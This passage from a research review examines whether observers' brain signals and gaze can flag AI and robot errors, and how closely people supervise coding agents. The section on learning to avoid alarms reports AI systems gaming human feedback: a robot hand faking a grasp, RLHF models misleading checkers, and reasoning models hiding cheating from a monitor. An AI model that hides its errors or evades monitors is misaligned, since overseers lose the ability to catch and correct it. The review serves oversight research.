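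In 2015 Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues let a device try movements and used people's ErrPs to identify the wrong ones, so people didn't have to control every movement. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes this as teaching neuroprosthetics (brain-controlled devices) in scenarios of varying complexity. In 2017 Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues had a robot learn which action each of a person's hand gestures called for. When the robot guessed wrong, they used the person's brain response to make it less likely to repeat that guess.

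More recent work adds the brain response to an ordinary reward for the task. At each step *t*, the decoder estimates the probability e_t that an observer would regard the agent's latest action as an error. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined the two as

r_total(t) = r_task(t) + α(0.5 − e_t).

The task reward r_task covers only success and collisions, and the weight α determines how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, the reward falls by 0.12 for an action that the decoder rates 90% likely to be an error and rises by 0.09 for one it rates 20% likely.

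Learning can make use of a weak decoder because the agent tries similar actions many times. Suppose the decoder outputs 1 for an error and 0 for a correct action, and that it flags a fraction s of wrong actions and a fraction f of correct ones. Before weighting, the brain term then averages 0.5 − s for wrong actions and 0.5 − f for correct ones. Correct actions therefore earn s − f more on average, however common errors are. A detector that flags 60% of errors and 40% of correct actions would be too unreliable to use as an alarm, but over thousands of attempts it would still push the agent towards correct actions. This works only if the false alarms are random. If observers are regularly surprised by a particular correct action, the agent will learn to avoid it, however many attempts it makes.

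In an early test with a simulated robot arm, a brain signal provided much of the benefit of a carefully designed reward. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained the arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. In the last third of training, the arm never succeeded with the task reward alone. It succeeded in 39% of attempts when the researchers added the brain signal, and in 54% when they instead added a hand-written reward for staying close to the best path.

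Kim, Shin and Jang then varied the weight in a similar task and trained the arm for longer. The spreads below are standard deviations.

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
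| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm seems to do better with a moderate weight and worse with a heavy one, but the results vary so much that this pattern is uncertain. A standard deviation of 0.45 is close to the largest possible for a mean success rate of 0.37, so in most evaluations the arm must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The researchers also repeated the training at a weight of 0.3 with decoders for 12 people, five times each. For nearly all of them, the arm learned faster than with the task reward alone, which is stronger evidence than the table. Their conclusion that small and moderate weights reduce collisions has less support, because mean collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and barely fell at 0.3.

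At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also succeeded least often. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise in the brain signal, which made the arm too cautious. The formula may also have contributed, because any step with e_t below 0.5 earns a small bonus. An arm that hovers harmlessly can therefore keep collecting points without ever lifting the object.

A larger problem is that nobody watched the arm. The EEG came from an existing recording of 12 people, who had apparently watched a real robot turn its head in the right or wrong direction. The paper on weights does not explain how the researchers matched these recordings to the simulated arm's movements. If a rule decided which movements should receive an "error" recording, it already used the information that the brain signal was supposed to supply. Without such a rule, the feedback had no connection to what the arm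 was doing. A comparison with shuffled recordings would have helped show which was the case, but the researchers compared the signal only with the task reward. The two studies are therefore best read as tests of how much decoder noise a learning algorithm can tolerate, not as evidence that a person taught a robot arm by watching it.

### Learning from blood flow

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) is another candidate for a learning signal, besides EEG. It shines infrared light through the forehead and estimates changes in blood flow in the front of the brain from the light that returns. The equipment can be a headband and tolerates movement better than EEG.

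Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, each agent acted well at first, then started to fail. The researchers distinguished two degrees of failure. For example, a moderately bad robot arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, while the worst one jerked about or threw the block.

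Their software distinguished good behaviour from bad with an average *F1 score* of 67%, a measure that combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was 46% when the software had to distinguish three levels of performance. Adding a small amount of the user's own data to a model trained on other people raised the two-level score by 17% and the three-level score by 41%. The researchers have not yet trained an agent on this signal.

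Blood flow lags behind brain activity by five to seven seconds, which makes it hard to use for learning. A bird that flaps twice a second makes 10 to 14 more moves before the response to a bad one appears. The signal may therefore be better suited to judging a whole attempt than to identifying the action that went wrong. A graded score for each attempt could still help, because it contains more information than success or failure.

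### Wrong goals and wrong methods

Even with a perfect ErrP decoder, an agent would learn only that something was wrong. Suppose a thirsty person watches a robot pick up a cup and reacts as if to an error. The robot may have misunderstood what the person wants, in which case it needs a new goal. Or it may have understood but chosen an odd way to provide it, and so need a new plan.

In September 2026, KAIST, a South Korean university, announced *Neural Value Alignment*, a method that tries to separate these cases. Xin Xu, Sang Wan Lee and colleagues developed it with Microsoft Research Asia. It uses two signals from theories of learning. A *reward prediction error* occurs when the outcome is better or worse than a person expected, and the team associates it with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. A *state prediction error* occurs when events take an unexpected course, and the team associates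 it with an agent that pursues the right goal in an unexpected way.

Researchers recorded EEG from people watching an AI system perform tasks. The brain responses differed between wrong goals and wrong methods, with a third pattern when both occurred together, and the team trained software to tell them apart. They tested the agent's adaptation only in simulation, where an agent that used both signals adjusted faster to a sudden change of goal than agents that used only one signal or only the person's behaviour. It also coped when some of the feedback was missing. The experiments support the claim that EEG can distinguish the two kinds of error, but nobody has yet shown a person and an agent correcting errors together in this way.

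In this scheme, a "wrong" method is one the person did not expect. If the robot brings a cold bottle from the fridge instead of filling the cup, the person may be surprised but entirely satisfied. Because the brain response depends on surprise, an agent that treats every state prediction error as a fault would give up the better method and keep to the ones people expect. The same dependence on surprise causes false alarms when the signal is used to detect errors.

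### Learning to avoid alarms instead of errors

The main objection to training on observers' reactions is that the reward depends on the alarm rather than the error. By the chain formula, an error raises an alarm only if the observer can see it, attends to it, recognises it and reacts. Training can therefore reduce alarms either by reducing errors or by making any of these steps less likely.

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its actions wrong and 60% of those errors raise an alarm. Ignoring false alarms, that makes six alarms per hundred actions. Halving the errors would reduce this to three. Making the same number of errors but making them harder to notice, so that only 20% raise an alarm, would reduce it to two. A learning algorithm that penalises alarms will therefore favour the second change. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because trial and error reinforces whatever behaviour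 gets more reward.

Errors that people expect tend to evoke weaker brain responses, even when the errors are just as visible. An agent that makes the same mistake every day could therefore receive a weaker and weaker penalty for it.

None of the ErrP experiments could have revealed such behaviour in the robot arms, because the people who supplied the EEG never saw the arms. But researchers have observed it in AI systems trained on deliberate human approval. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's judgements of short video clips. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

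A subtler version of this problem has appeared in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human-style approval, then had people check their answers under time pressure. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming problems.

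An involuntary signal may not help when a robot's behaviour misleads the observer. Politeness and laziness can't distort the signal as they can deliberate feedback, but an observer who wrongly believes that the robot has grasped an object has no error to react to. A brain response would be more reliable than deliberate feedback in such cases only if it occurred for errors that the observer failed to recognise.

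### Monitoring without training

One option is to use the signal to monitor the agent but not to train it. If alarms do not affect the agent's reward, the agent is not trained to avoid them, so a fall in alarms is better evidence that it is making fewer errors.

Research on a different signal supports this. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one AI model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the second model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it could learn to keep cheating without writing down its intention. They recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning, so that it would remain useful for monitoring. Their monitor was software that read text, so the result applies to brain responses only by analogy, but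 the mechanism requires just a reward that falls when a monitor raises an alarm.

The two uses are hard to keep apart. If engineers test ten versions of an agent and release the one that causes the fewest alarms, they select for errors that don't trigger an alarm as well as for fewer errors, though less strongly than training would. Automatic undo can have a similar effect if the agent is still learning from its task reward, because it may get more reward when the user doesn't notice an action that the system would otherwise reverse.

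A compromise is to train the agent on the result of an inspection instead of on the watcher's reaction. A reaction would prompt someone to check the action, and the agent would lose reward only if the action proved wrong. A surprising but sensible detour would not be penalised. This would still miss concealed errors, because they cause no reaction. Engineers would also need to inspect a random sample of actions that caused no reaction, and penalise any errors there at least as heavily as those found after a reaction.

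The risk that an arm will learn only to look successful depends on what else the engineers can measure. In the simulated can task, a program can check whether the can reached its goal, so the engineers would soon notice such an arm. The risk is greatest when the observer's reaction is the only evidence of a mistake, which is also when a brain signal would be most useful as a reward.

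## Errors that observers miss

Training an agent on people's reactions can teach it to hide its errors, but people also miss many errors that the agent hasn't hidden. There is no reaction to detect if nobody is watching. When someone looks straight at an error and sees nothing wrong, a detector can catch it only if their eyes or brain respond anyway.

### How closely people supervise coding agents

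Some of the best data on supervision come from *coding agents*, AI systems that write software by reading files, editing them and running commands. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), earlier interviews with developers identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Only real-time monitoring lets an observer see an error as it happens. People who review the work afterwards react to the finished result, which may no longer show the step that went wrong.

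Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate over one week for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which asked for permission before only 15.8% of its actions. Users turned the requests off from the start in 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions and 13.4% of Kiro sessions.

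A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive, because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in an artificial project. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

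The test doesn't show why the others approved the command. Some may not have read it, and some may have read it without realising it was dangerous. Others may have noticed the danger but approved it anyway because the project wasn't theirs. An eye tracker could have identified the people who never looked at the command, and EEG might have identified those who noticed the danger but approved it anyway. Developers working on their own code have more to lose and may be more careful.

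Anthropic published the test to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. They therefore added little to the check, and were less likely to notice a dangerous command if the check had missed it.

People do much better when they expect trouble. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 rounds of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, some did so by blocking almost everything, and only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

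The game and Anthropic's test used different commands and different people, so the rarity of threats may explain only part of the gap. But most experiments on error-related brain responses resemble the game in that errors are common and participants are often looking for them. Those participants probably notice a far larger share of errors than people would in everyday use.

Supervision also changes with experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They seem to have shifted from checking every action to stepping in when something catches their attention. A passive signal could supplement those interruptions only while they are looking at the agent's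 work.

When another AI system reviews the agent's actions, people may see almost none of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative example from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 720 would have required a person's approval under the old settings, but with automatic review the agent stopped to ask a person only three times.

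People who review an agent's code carefully can still miss errors in the actions they approve. In a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, reported in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) links such lapses to the effort of supervision. In its survey, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

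### Complacency towards automation

Researchers studied similar lapses in aircraft cockpits long before coding agents existed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) summarises two findings from this research. In *automation bias*, people follow an automated recommendation against their own correct judgment. In *automation complacency*, busy people monitor a system less well, especially if they trust it.

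Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, usually called an error of *commission*, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, usually called an error of *omission* (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Omissions are particularly hard to detect from the observer's reactions, because the system has produced nothing for the observer to find odd.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled medical images with an AI system's help, and an independent radiologist's judgment served as the reference. On the 27 unambiguous images, participants wrongly accepted the AI's answer 7.8% of the time. In every such case, the AI had missed a real abnormality. There may have been few false findings to accept, because the radiologist's corrections reclassified some of the AI's apparent false findings as correct. The result therefore doesn't necessarily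 mean that people are better at rejecting false findings than at noticing missed abnormalities.

Sometimes it is reasonable not to look. Suppose that an agent's action is wrong with probability *p*, that a check would catch the error with probability *d*, that the error would cost *C* and that the check costs *k*. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × C > k.

If checking an action takes 20 seconds and catches half of the errors, and an error wastes an hour, checking saves time only if more than about 1.1% of actions are wrong. A user whose agent errs once in 200 actions is better off not checking, unless the agent makes a mistake that wastes far more than an hour.

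As agents improve, people have less reason to watch them. Rare errors evoke a stronger brain response, but this doesn't help detect the errors if the observer has stopped watching.

### When AI help makes errors harder to recognise

People can also fail to recognise errors when they are paid to look for them. Shi and colleagues collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people supervise AI, such as whether a plan is safe or whether a model is lying. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

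Some groups worked unaided. Others received up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to many of them. The researchers compared the groups' accuracy on questions that the same model had answered correctly or incorrectly alone. The figures for questions the models answered correctly are derived from other results in the paper.

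| Questions | Unaided | With Sonnet's help | Unaided | With Gemini's help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Model answered correctly | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Model answered incorrectly | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong. In every 1,000 questions, unaided groups correctly answered about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, while groups with Sonnet's help correctly answered about 71 of that kind. Accuracy on detailed plans that were unsafe also fell, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

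The unaided groups never saw Sonnet's answer, so their 36.7% measures how often people answered correctly when Sonnet was wrong, not how often they noticed its mistake. The researchers also have no record of assigning people to conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the drop was similar with both kinds of help.

Participants seem to have been convinced by the same wrong answers that Sonnet preferred, rather than simply deferring to the AI. They could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. Yet when that answer was wrong and the right one was also on the list, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the right one on questions about lying models, and 16% on questions about which reply a user would prefer. A detector has no objection to pick up from someone who is convinced by a wrong answer.

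Experts may not notice how much an AI has influenced them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Because both options were defensible, the study did not test error detection. But because the agent's preferences were random, the study shows more clearly than Shi and colleagues' comparison that the agent changed people's decisions.

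### Brain responses to AI errors that people missed

An ERN can still occur when people don't notice their own errors. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied whether the brain also responds to an AI system's errors when observers miss them. They recorded the EEG of 27 people checking image descriptions for *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements by an AI.

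A small AI model described 60 pictures, and the researchers chose one accurate and one clearly hallucinated sentence about each. The hallucinations included objects that weren't there, wrong numbers and wrong positions. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds per word. They then pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched the picture.

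People judged 84% of the sentences correctly. The accuracy for each type of hallucination implies that each person missed about seven of the 60 hallucinations and wrongly rejected about 12 accurate sentences.

Hallucinated words that people caught produced a larger brain response than accurate words at about 100, 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds. The first two times correspond to early waves linked to attention, and the last two to the N400 and the P600. Responses to hallucinated words that people missed did not differ significantly from responses to accurate words at any of these times. The researchers also trained software to distinguish the three kinds of word, and the sentences that contained them. The ranges below cover three methods, each tested on people whose data was used in training and on new people.

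| What the software had to tell apart | AUC for words | AUC for sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught hallucinations and accurate text | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed hallucinations and accurate text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Caught and missed hallucinations | 0.46–0.55 | 0.47–0.51 |

Zhu and colleagues found that software could detect hallucinations from readers' EEG when the readers noticed them, but did no better than guessing when they didn't.

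The results for hallucinations that participants caught are much better than Gherman and Zander's for false statements. But participants were searching for mismatches, so part of the response may have come from finding what they were looking for. Someone reading a chatbot's answer for information might produce a weaker signal. Everyone also read the same sentences, so software tested on a new person had already learned from other people's responses to those sentences.

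The evidence on missed hallucinations is weaker than it looks, because the three rows of the table are hard to reconcile. If missed hallucinations produced the same brain activity as accurate text, software should have been able to distinguish them from caught hallucinations almost as easily as it distinguished accurate text from caught hallucinations, but it could not. The most likely explanation is that seven missed hallucinations per person were too few for the software to learn from. If so, the poor result in the middle row may also reflect too little data rather than the absence of a signal.

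The averaged responses have the same limitation. Suppose that single-trial noise is typically 10 microvolts and that each person contributes seven missed words and 48 accurate ones. The noise in one person's difference between the two averages is then

√(10²/7 + 10²/48) ≈ 4.0 microvolts,

which falls to about 0.8 when averaged over 27 people. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference, an experiment needs it to be about 2.8 times the noise, or 2.2 microvolts here. That is slightly more than the whole gap between observed errors and correct actions in the flanker studies, where observers could easily see the errors. Averaging over neighbouring electrodes would help somewhat, but a weak trace of a missed error could still have escaped notice. Zhu and colleagues themselves rule out only medium and large effects.

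They also suggest that people may have subconsciously registered the conflict even when they missed the hallucination, because the N400 did not differ significantly between caught and missed hallucinations. But the N400 to missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from the N400 to accurate words either. The recordings were too noisy to show whether it was closer to the response to caught hallucinations or to accurate words.

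A more sensitive experiment would use subtler errors, so that each person missed dozens. Researchers could also train software on responses to caught errors and test it on responses to missed ones. If the software scored missed errors higher than accurate text, that would mean the brain had registered them and that training didn't require missed examples.

Even if missed errors do leave a trace in observers' gaze or brain responses, it might not be very useful. Suppose that people recognise 20.6% of an AI's errors, as Shi and colleagues' groups did with Sonnet's help, and that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.94 for recognised errors means that the detector flags 82% of them. If people respond to missed errors just as they do to correct text, the detector flags 25% of all errors, some of them only by chance. If the AUC for missed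 errors is 0.57, the highest in the table, it flags 29% of all errors.

### Looking without noticing

The evidence that missed errors leave a trace is better for gaze than for brain responses. In the chest X-ray research described earlier, readers looked for a long time at nearly half of the nodules they missed. A system that tracked their gaze could have pointed out those nodules, but it would also have pointed out harmless spots that readers had studied closely.

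A long look at a false sentence is harder to interpret than a radiologist's long look at a scan, because readers also slow down for unfamiliar words and difficult ideas. Radiologists check each image for a limited set of abnormalities, while an AI agent's work can be wrong in many more ways. A missed error may also get only an ordinary glance, as the gorilla in the lung scans did on average.

Gaze is more informative when an error conflicts with what the person intends or believes, as in the button game and after false clicks in virtual reality. In both cases, the system could compare the person's behaviour with the instruction it had given or the click it had registered. When a reader believes a chatbot's false statement, there is no mismatch between the reader's gaze and the chatbot's output.

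### Using EEG when an AI misleads a team

An observer's brain might also contain correct information that the person fails to act on. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, looked for such information in 17 people who watched the view from a virtual drone. Whenever an object appeared, a coloured frame showed how the AI had classified it, with red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong. They had two and a half seconds to give their own answer, and then rated their confidence in it.

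The researchers later combined the recordings into simulated teams. Software estimated how much weight to give each person's answer, using EEG recorded before they answered. The table shows the accuracy of eight-person teams in dim light, which made the task harder.

| How the team combined its answers | All trials | Trials in which the AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 42.6% |
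| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Votes weighted by EEG | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Votes weighted by both | 93.3% | 63.2% |

When the AI was wrong, majority decisions were less accurate than chance, because the same false cue had misled most of the team. EEG weighting raised accuracy in these cases by 26 percentage points. A real team doesn't know when the AI is wrong, so the results for all trials are a better guide to practical value. In those results, EEG weighting did barely better than asking people how sure they were, although using both was better than either alone.

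EEG weighting must also have made teams less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that the AI was wrong in roughly one trial in six. If so, EEG-weighted teams were right about 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 99% for a majority vote.

Baker and colleagues propose an explanation for the benefit. In people who followed the AI's false cue, the brain response recorded over the back of the head still differed between targets and other objects. They take this as a sign that the visual system had identified the object correctly before the person followed the AI's advice. If they are right, brain responses can contain evidence of an AI's error that the person doesn't report.

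But the colour of the frames could also explain the difference in brain responses. Whenever the AI was wrong, targets had blue frames and other objects had red ones, so a response to colour alone would also have differed between them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing targets and other objects in frames of the same colour.

The frontal part of the brain's response was strong when people resisted the false cue and weak when they followed it, so the brain's monitoring system seems to have been least active when people most needed it. Somon's group found that difficulty can also weaken observers' responses. A detector that relies on this frontal response may therefore miss errors in the same situations as the observer.

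### Training people to notice errors

Researchers could try to strengthen a faint brain signal instead of extracting it. Deland Liu, José del R. Millán and colleagues tried this in a 2026 study in *Advanced Science*, described in Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*. Participants used a joystick to move a cursor in a straight line towards a target. In random trials, the software rotated the cursor's path slightly.

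One group reported whether they had noticed a rotation and learned whether they were right. The other group instead learned whether software had detected an ErrP in their EEG. Both groups trained daily for five days. The group given EEG feedback learned to notice 3-degree rotations faster than the other group. EEG feedback also improved their detection of 6-degree rotations, though they did not learn those any faster. The Pe grew as people became better at noticing the rotations.

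The larger Pe may be a result of better perception rather than its cause, because this wave normally accompanies noticing an error. The improvement also doesn't prove that the brain responded to rotations people had missed, since the feedback might have helped mainly by confirming rotations they had barely noticed.

Participants were also moving the cursor themselves, so the benefit may not carry over to people who only watch an agent. And many of an AI's errors don't involve subtle perceptual differences. A reader who accepts a wrong date in a chatbot's summary can see the date but doesn't know the right one, and practice with a cursor wouldn't change that.

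Changing how people receive the AI's answer may be simpler. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion. *Trusting the Tool* describes *cognitive forcing*, which also reduces over-reliance. One form of it is asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

A passive detector could also benefit if people chose their own answer before seeing the AI's, because they could then compare the two. Roeder's participants showed a clear brain response when the answers differed. But once people have stated their answer, ordinary software can detect the disagreement without EEG. EEG would add information only if it showed how strongly they objected, or if they had formed an opinion without stating it.

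## Applying the method to AI agents that work with little supervision

Gaze and brain responses can reveal an agent's errors only when someone is watching the agent. In most experiments on error detection, a person sat in front of a robot or a screen with little to do but watch. But the user of a coding agent often describes a task, turns to something else and comes back to a finished set of changes.

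### Laboratory robots and software agents

The tangram robot's partner could see everything the robot did, because they had the same puzzle in front of them. A coding agent works through files and commands, many of which its user never sees. But once a user looks at an error, it may be easier to work out what they are reacting to than it is with a robot, because software can record exactly what is on the screen. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used a code editor add-on that matched developers' gaze to individual pieces of code.

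A robot's error usually has a clear beginning, such as when the arm turns towards the wrong piece. But a coding agent may misread a request in its first minute, write the faulty function half an hour later and finish an hour after that. The user's brain can respond only when they read the faulty line, or when the program crashes the following week. The agent fixes many errors before then, because a test fails. Someone who watched every step would react to those errors too, so some alarms would flag real errors that the agent was about to fix anyway.

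Laboratory observers also tend to know the right outcome, but the user of a coding agent may know what they want a program to do without knowing whether a particular line of code does it.

The method also requires a person to be watching the agent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines an agent's *50% time horizon* in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

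The exact length is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier measurements and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If the same applied to the new figure, it could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still more than a working day.

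These are hours of human work. An agent may need far fewer, but that doesn't make it easier to watch. If an agent did 27 hours of work in three, an observer would have to follow nine hours of work every hour. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months also grows about tenfold in a year, so a user who spent the same time watching would see about a tenth as large a share of the agent's longest tasks.

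Long tasks also make the base-rate problem worse. Suppose that a task takes 1,000 actions, that an error in any of them makes the task fail, and that the agent succeeds half the time. If errors are independent, only about 0.07% of the actions are wrong. Even if someone watched every action, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise about 160 false alarms for every true one.

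### The chain in three cases

The chain from error to alarm shows how differently the method would work for different agents. The table below applies it to three of them:

- A household robot puts dishes away while its owner is in the same room, doing something else about half the time.
- A voice assistant tells someone how to reset a boiler and gets a step wrong.
- A coding agent makes a mistake in a large set of changes, which a developer skims an hour later.

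All three users wear whatever equipment the detector needs. The probabilities are illustrative guesses, although some are close to measured values. For example, the robot's decoding probability matches the average sensitivity in the robot-steering experiment.

| Step, given that the earlier ones succeeded | Household robot | Voice assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The error is visible or audible | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
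| The observer attends to it | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| The observer recognises it | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The observer reacts | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The software decodes the reaction | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The system attributes it correctly | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **Errors that raise an alarm** | **20%** | **12%** | **1.7%** |
| With a perfect decoder | 29% | 21% | 3.4% |
| With a perfect weakest step | 41% | 41% | 6.7% |

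For the household robot, the owner's attention matters most. The owner knows where the cups and plates belong and would notice one in the wrong cupboard, but only by looking up at the right time. The robot could make a sound before a step it has marked as doubtful, so that the owner is more likely to look.

For the voice assistant, the main problem is recognition. The user hears every word but doesn't know how to reset a boiler, so they will object to a wrong instruction only if it conflicts with something they do know or can see. The assistant can catch a *misunderstood* instruction without relying on recognition, by comparing the user's gaze with the part it was referring to, as in the button game. If each of the other steps succeeded 95% of the time and decoding 84% of the time, this comparison would catch about 72% of misunderstandings.

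With the coding agent, attention is again the weakest step, but fixing it would not be enough. Only 6% of the errors are visible, seen and recognised, so no sensor could detect more than 6% unless the developer worked differently. The guesses would have to be very wrong to change that conclusion, because the final figure would need to be 12 times higher to match the household robot's.

The alarm would also come at least an hour late, which is too late if the agent has deleted a database without a backup.

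### Reading chatbot answers

Researchers have begun to record people's gaze as they read AI-generated text at their own pace, which is closer to normal use than reading one word at a time. Most of these experiments concern which answer people prefer rather than whether they notice an error.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Reviewers had preferred some of these answers and rejected others when the collection was first assembled. The participants spent longer per word on the rejected answers and fixated their words more often. Word length doesn't explain the difference, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words, which normally take more time to read.

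The effect was small. If the differences in reading time follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also averaged the recordings when several people had read the same answer, so the signal from a single reader is probably weaker. A rejected answer may also be awkward or incomplete rather than false.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, replaced the laboratory eye tracker with ordinary webcams. Online workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked a chatbot at least three questions and judged its answers. In about half the tasks, they compared answers from two models side by side. A website estimated where they were looking about ten times a second and also recorded their mouse activity.

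The researchers trained software to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then used its predictions to train eight small language models, and had another AI model score their answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the predictions | Gain in answer score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
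| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| People's stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

Gaze made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the language models improved more without it. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training picked up noise in the gaze data. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to scroll to read them. Stated preferences did surprisingly badly, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the training method gave more weight to confident predictions and the stated preferences came without a measure of confidence.

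The 64% may also be a little too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features with data from all the comparisons, including those they later used for testing. Without that selection, the same type of software reached 61%. A check with human judges covered only 30 questions and one language model, and the judges agreed only weakly with one another.

Chang's group found that people tended to read further into the answers they liked and spend more time on them. Lopez-Cardona's group measured time per word instead of total time, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. Someone may spend longer on a good answer because they read it to the end, but spend more time per word on a bad one because they struggle with each sentence. Longer reading times can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on how a system measures them.

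Neither experiment tested whether gaze reveals errors. Chang's group used capable chatbots, whose answers rarely contained mistakes that would be obvious to someone new to the topic. Readers may well have preferred some wrong answers.
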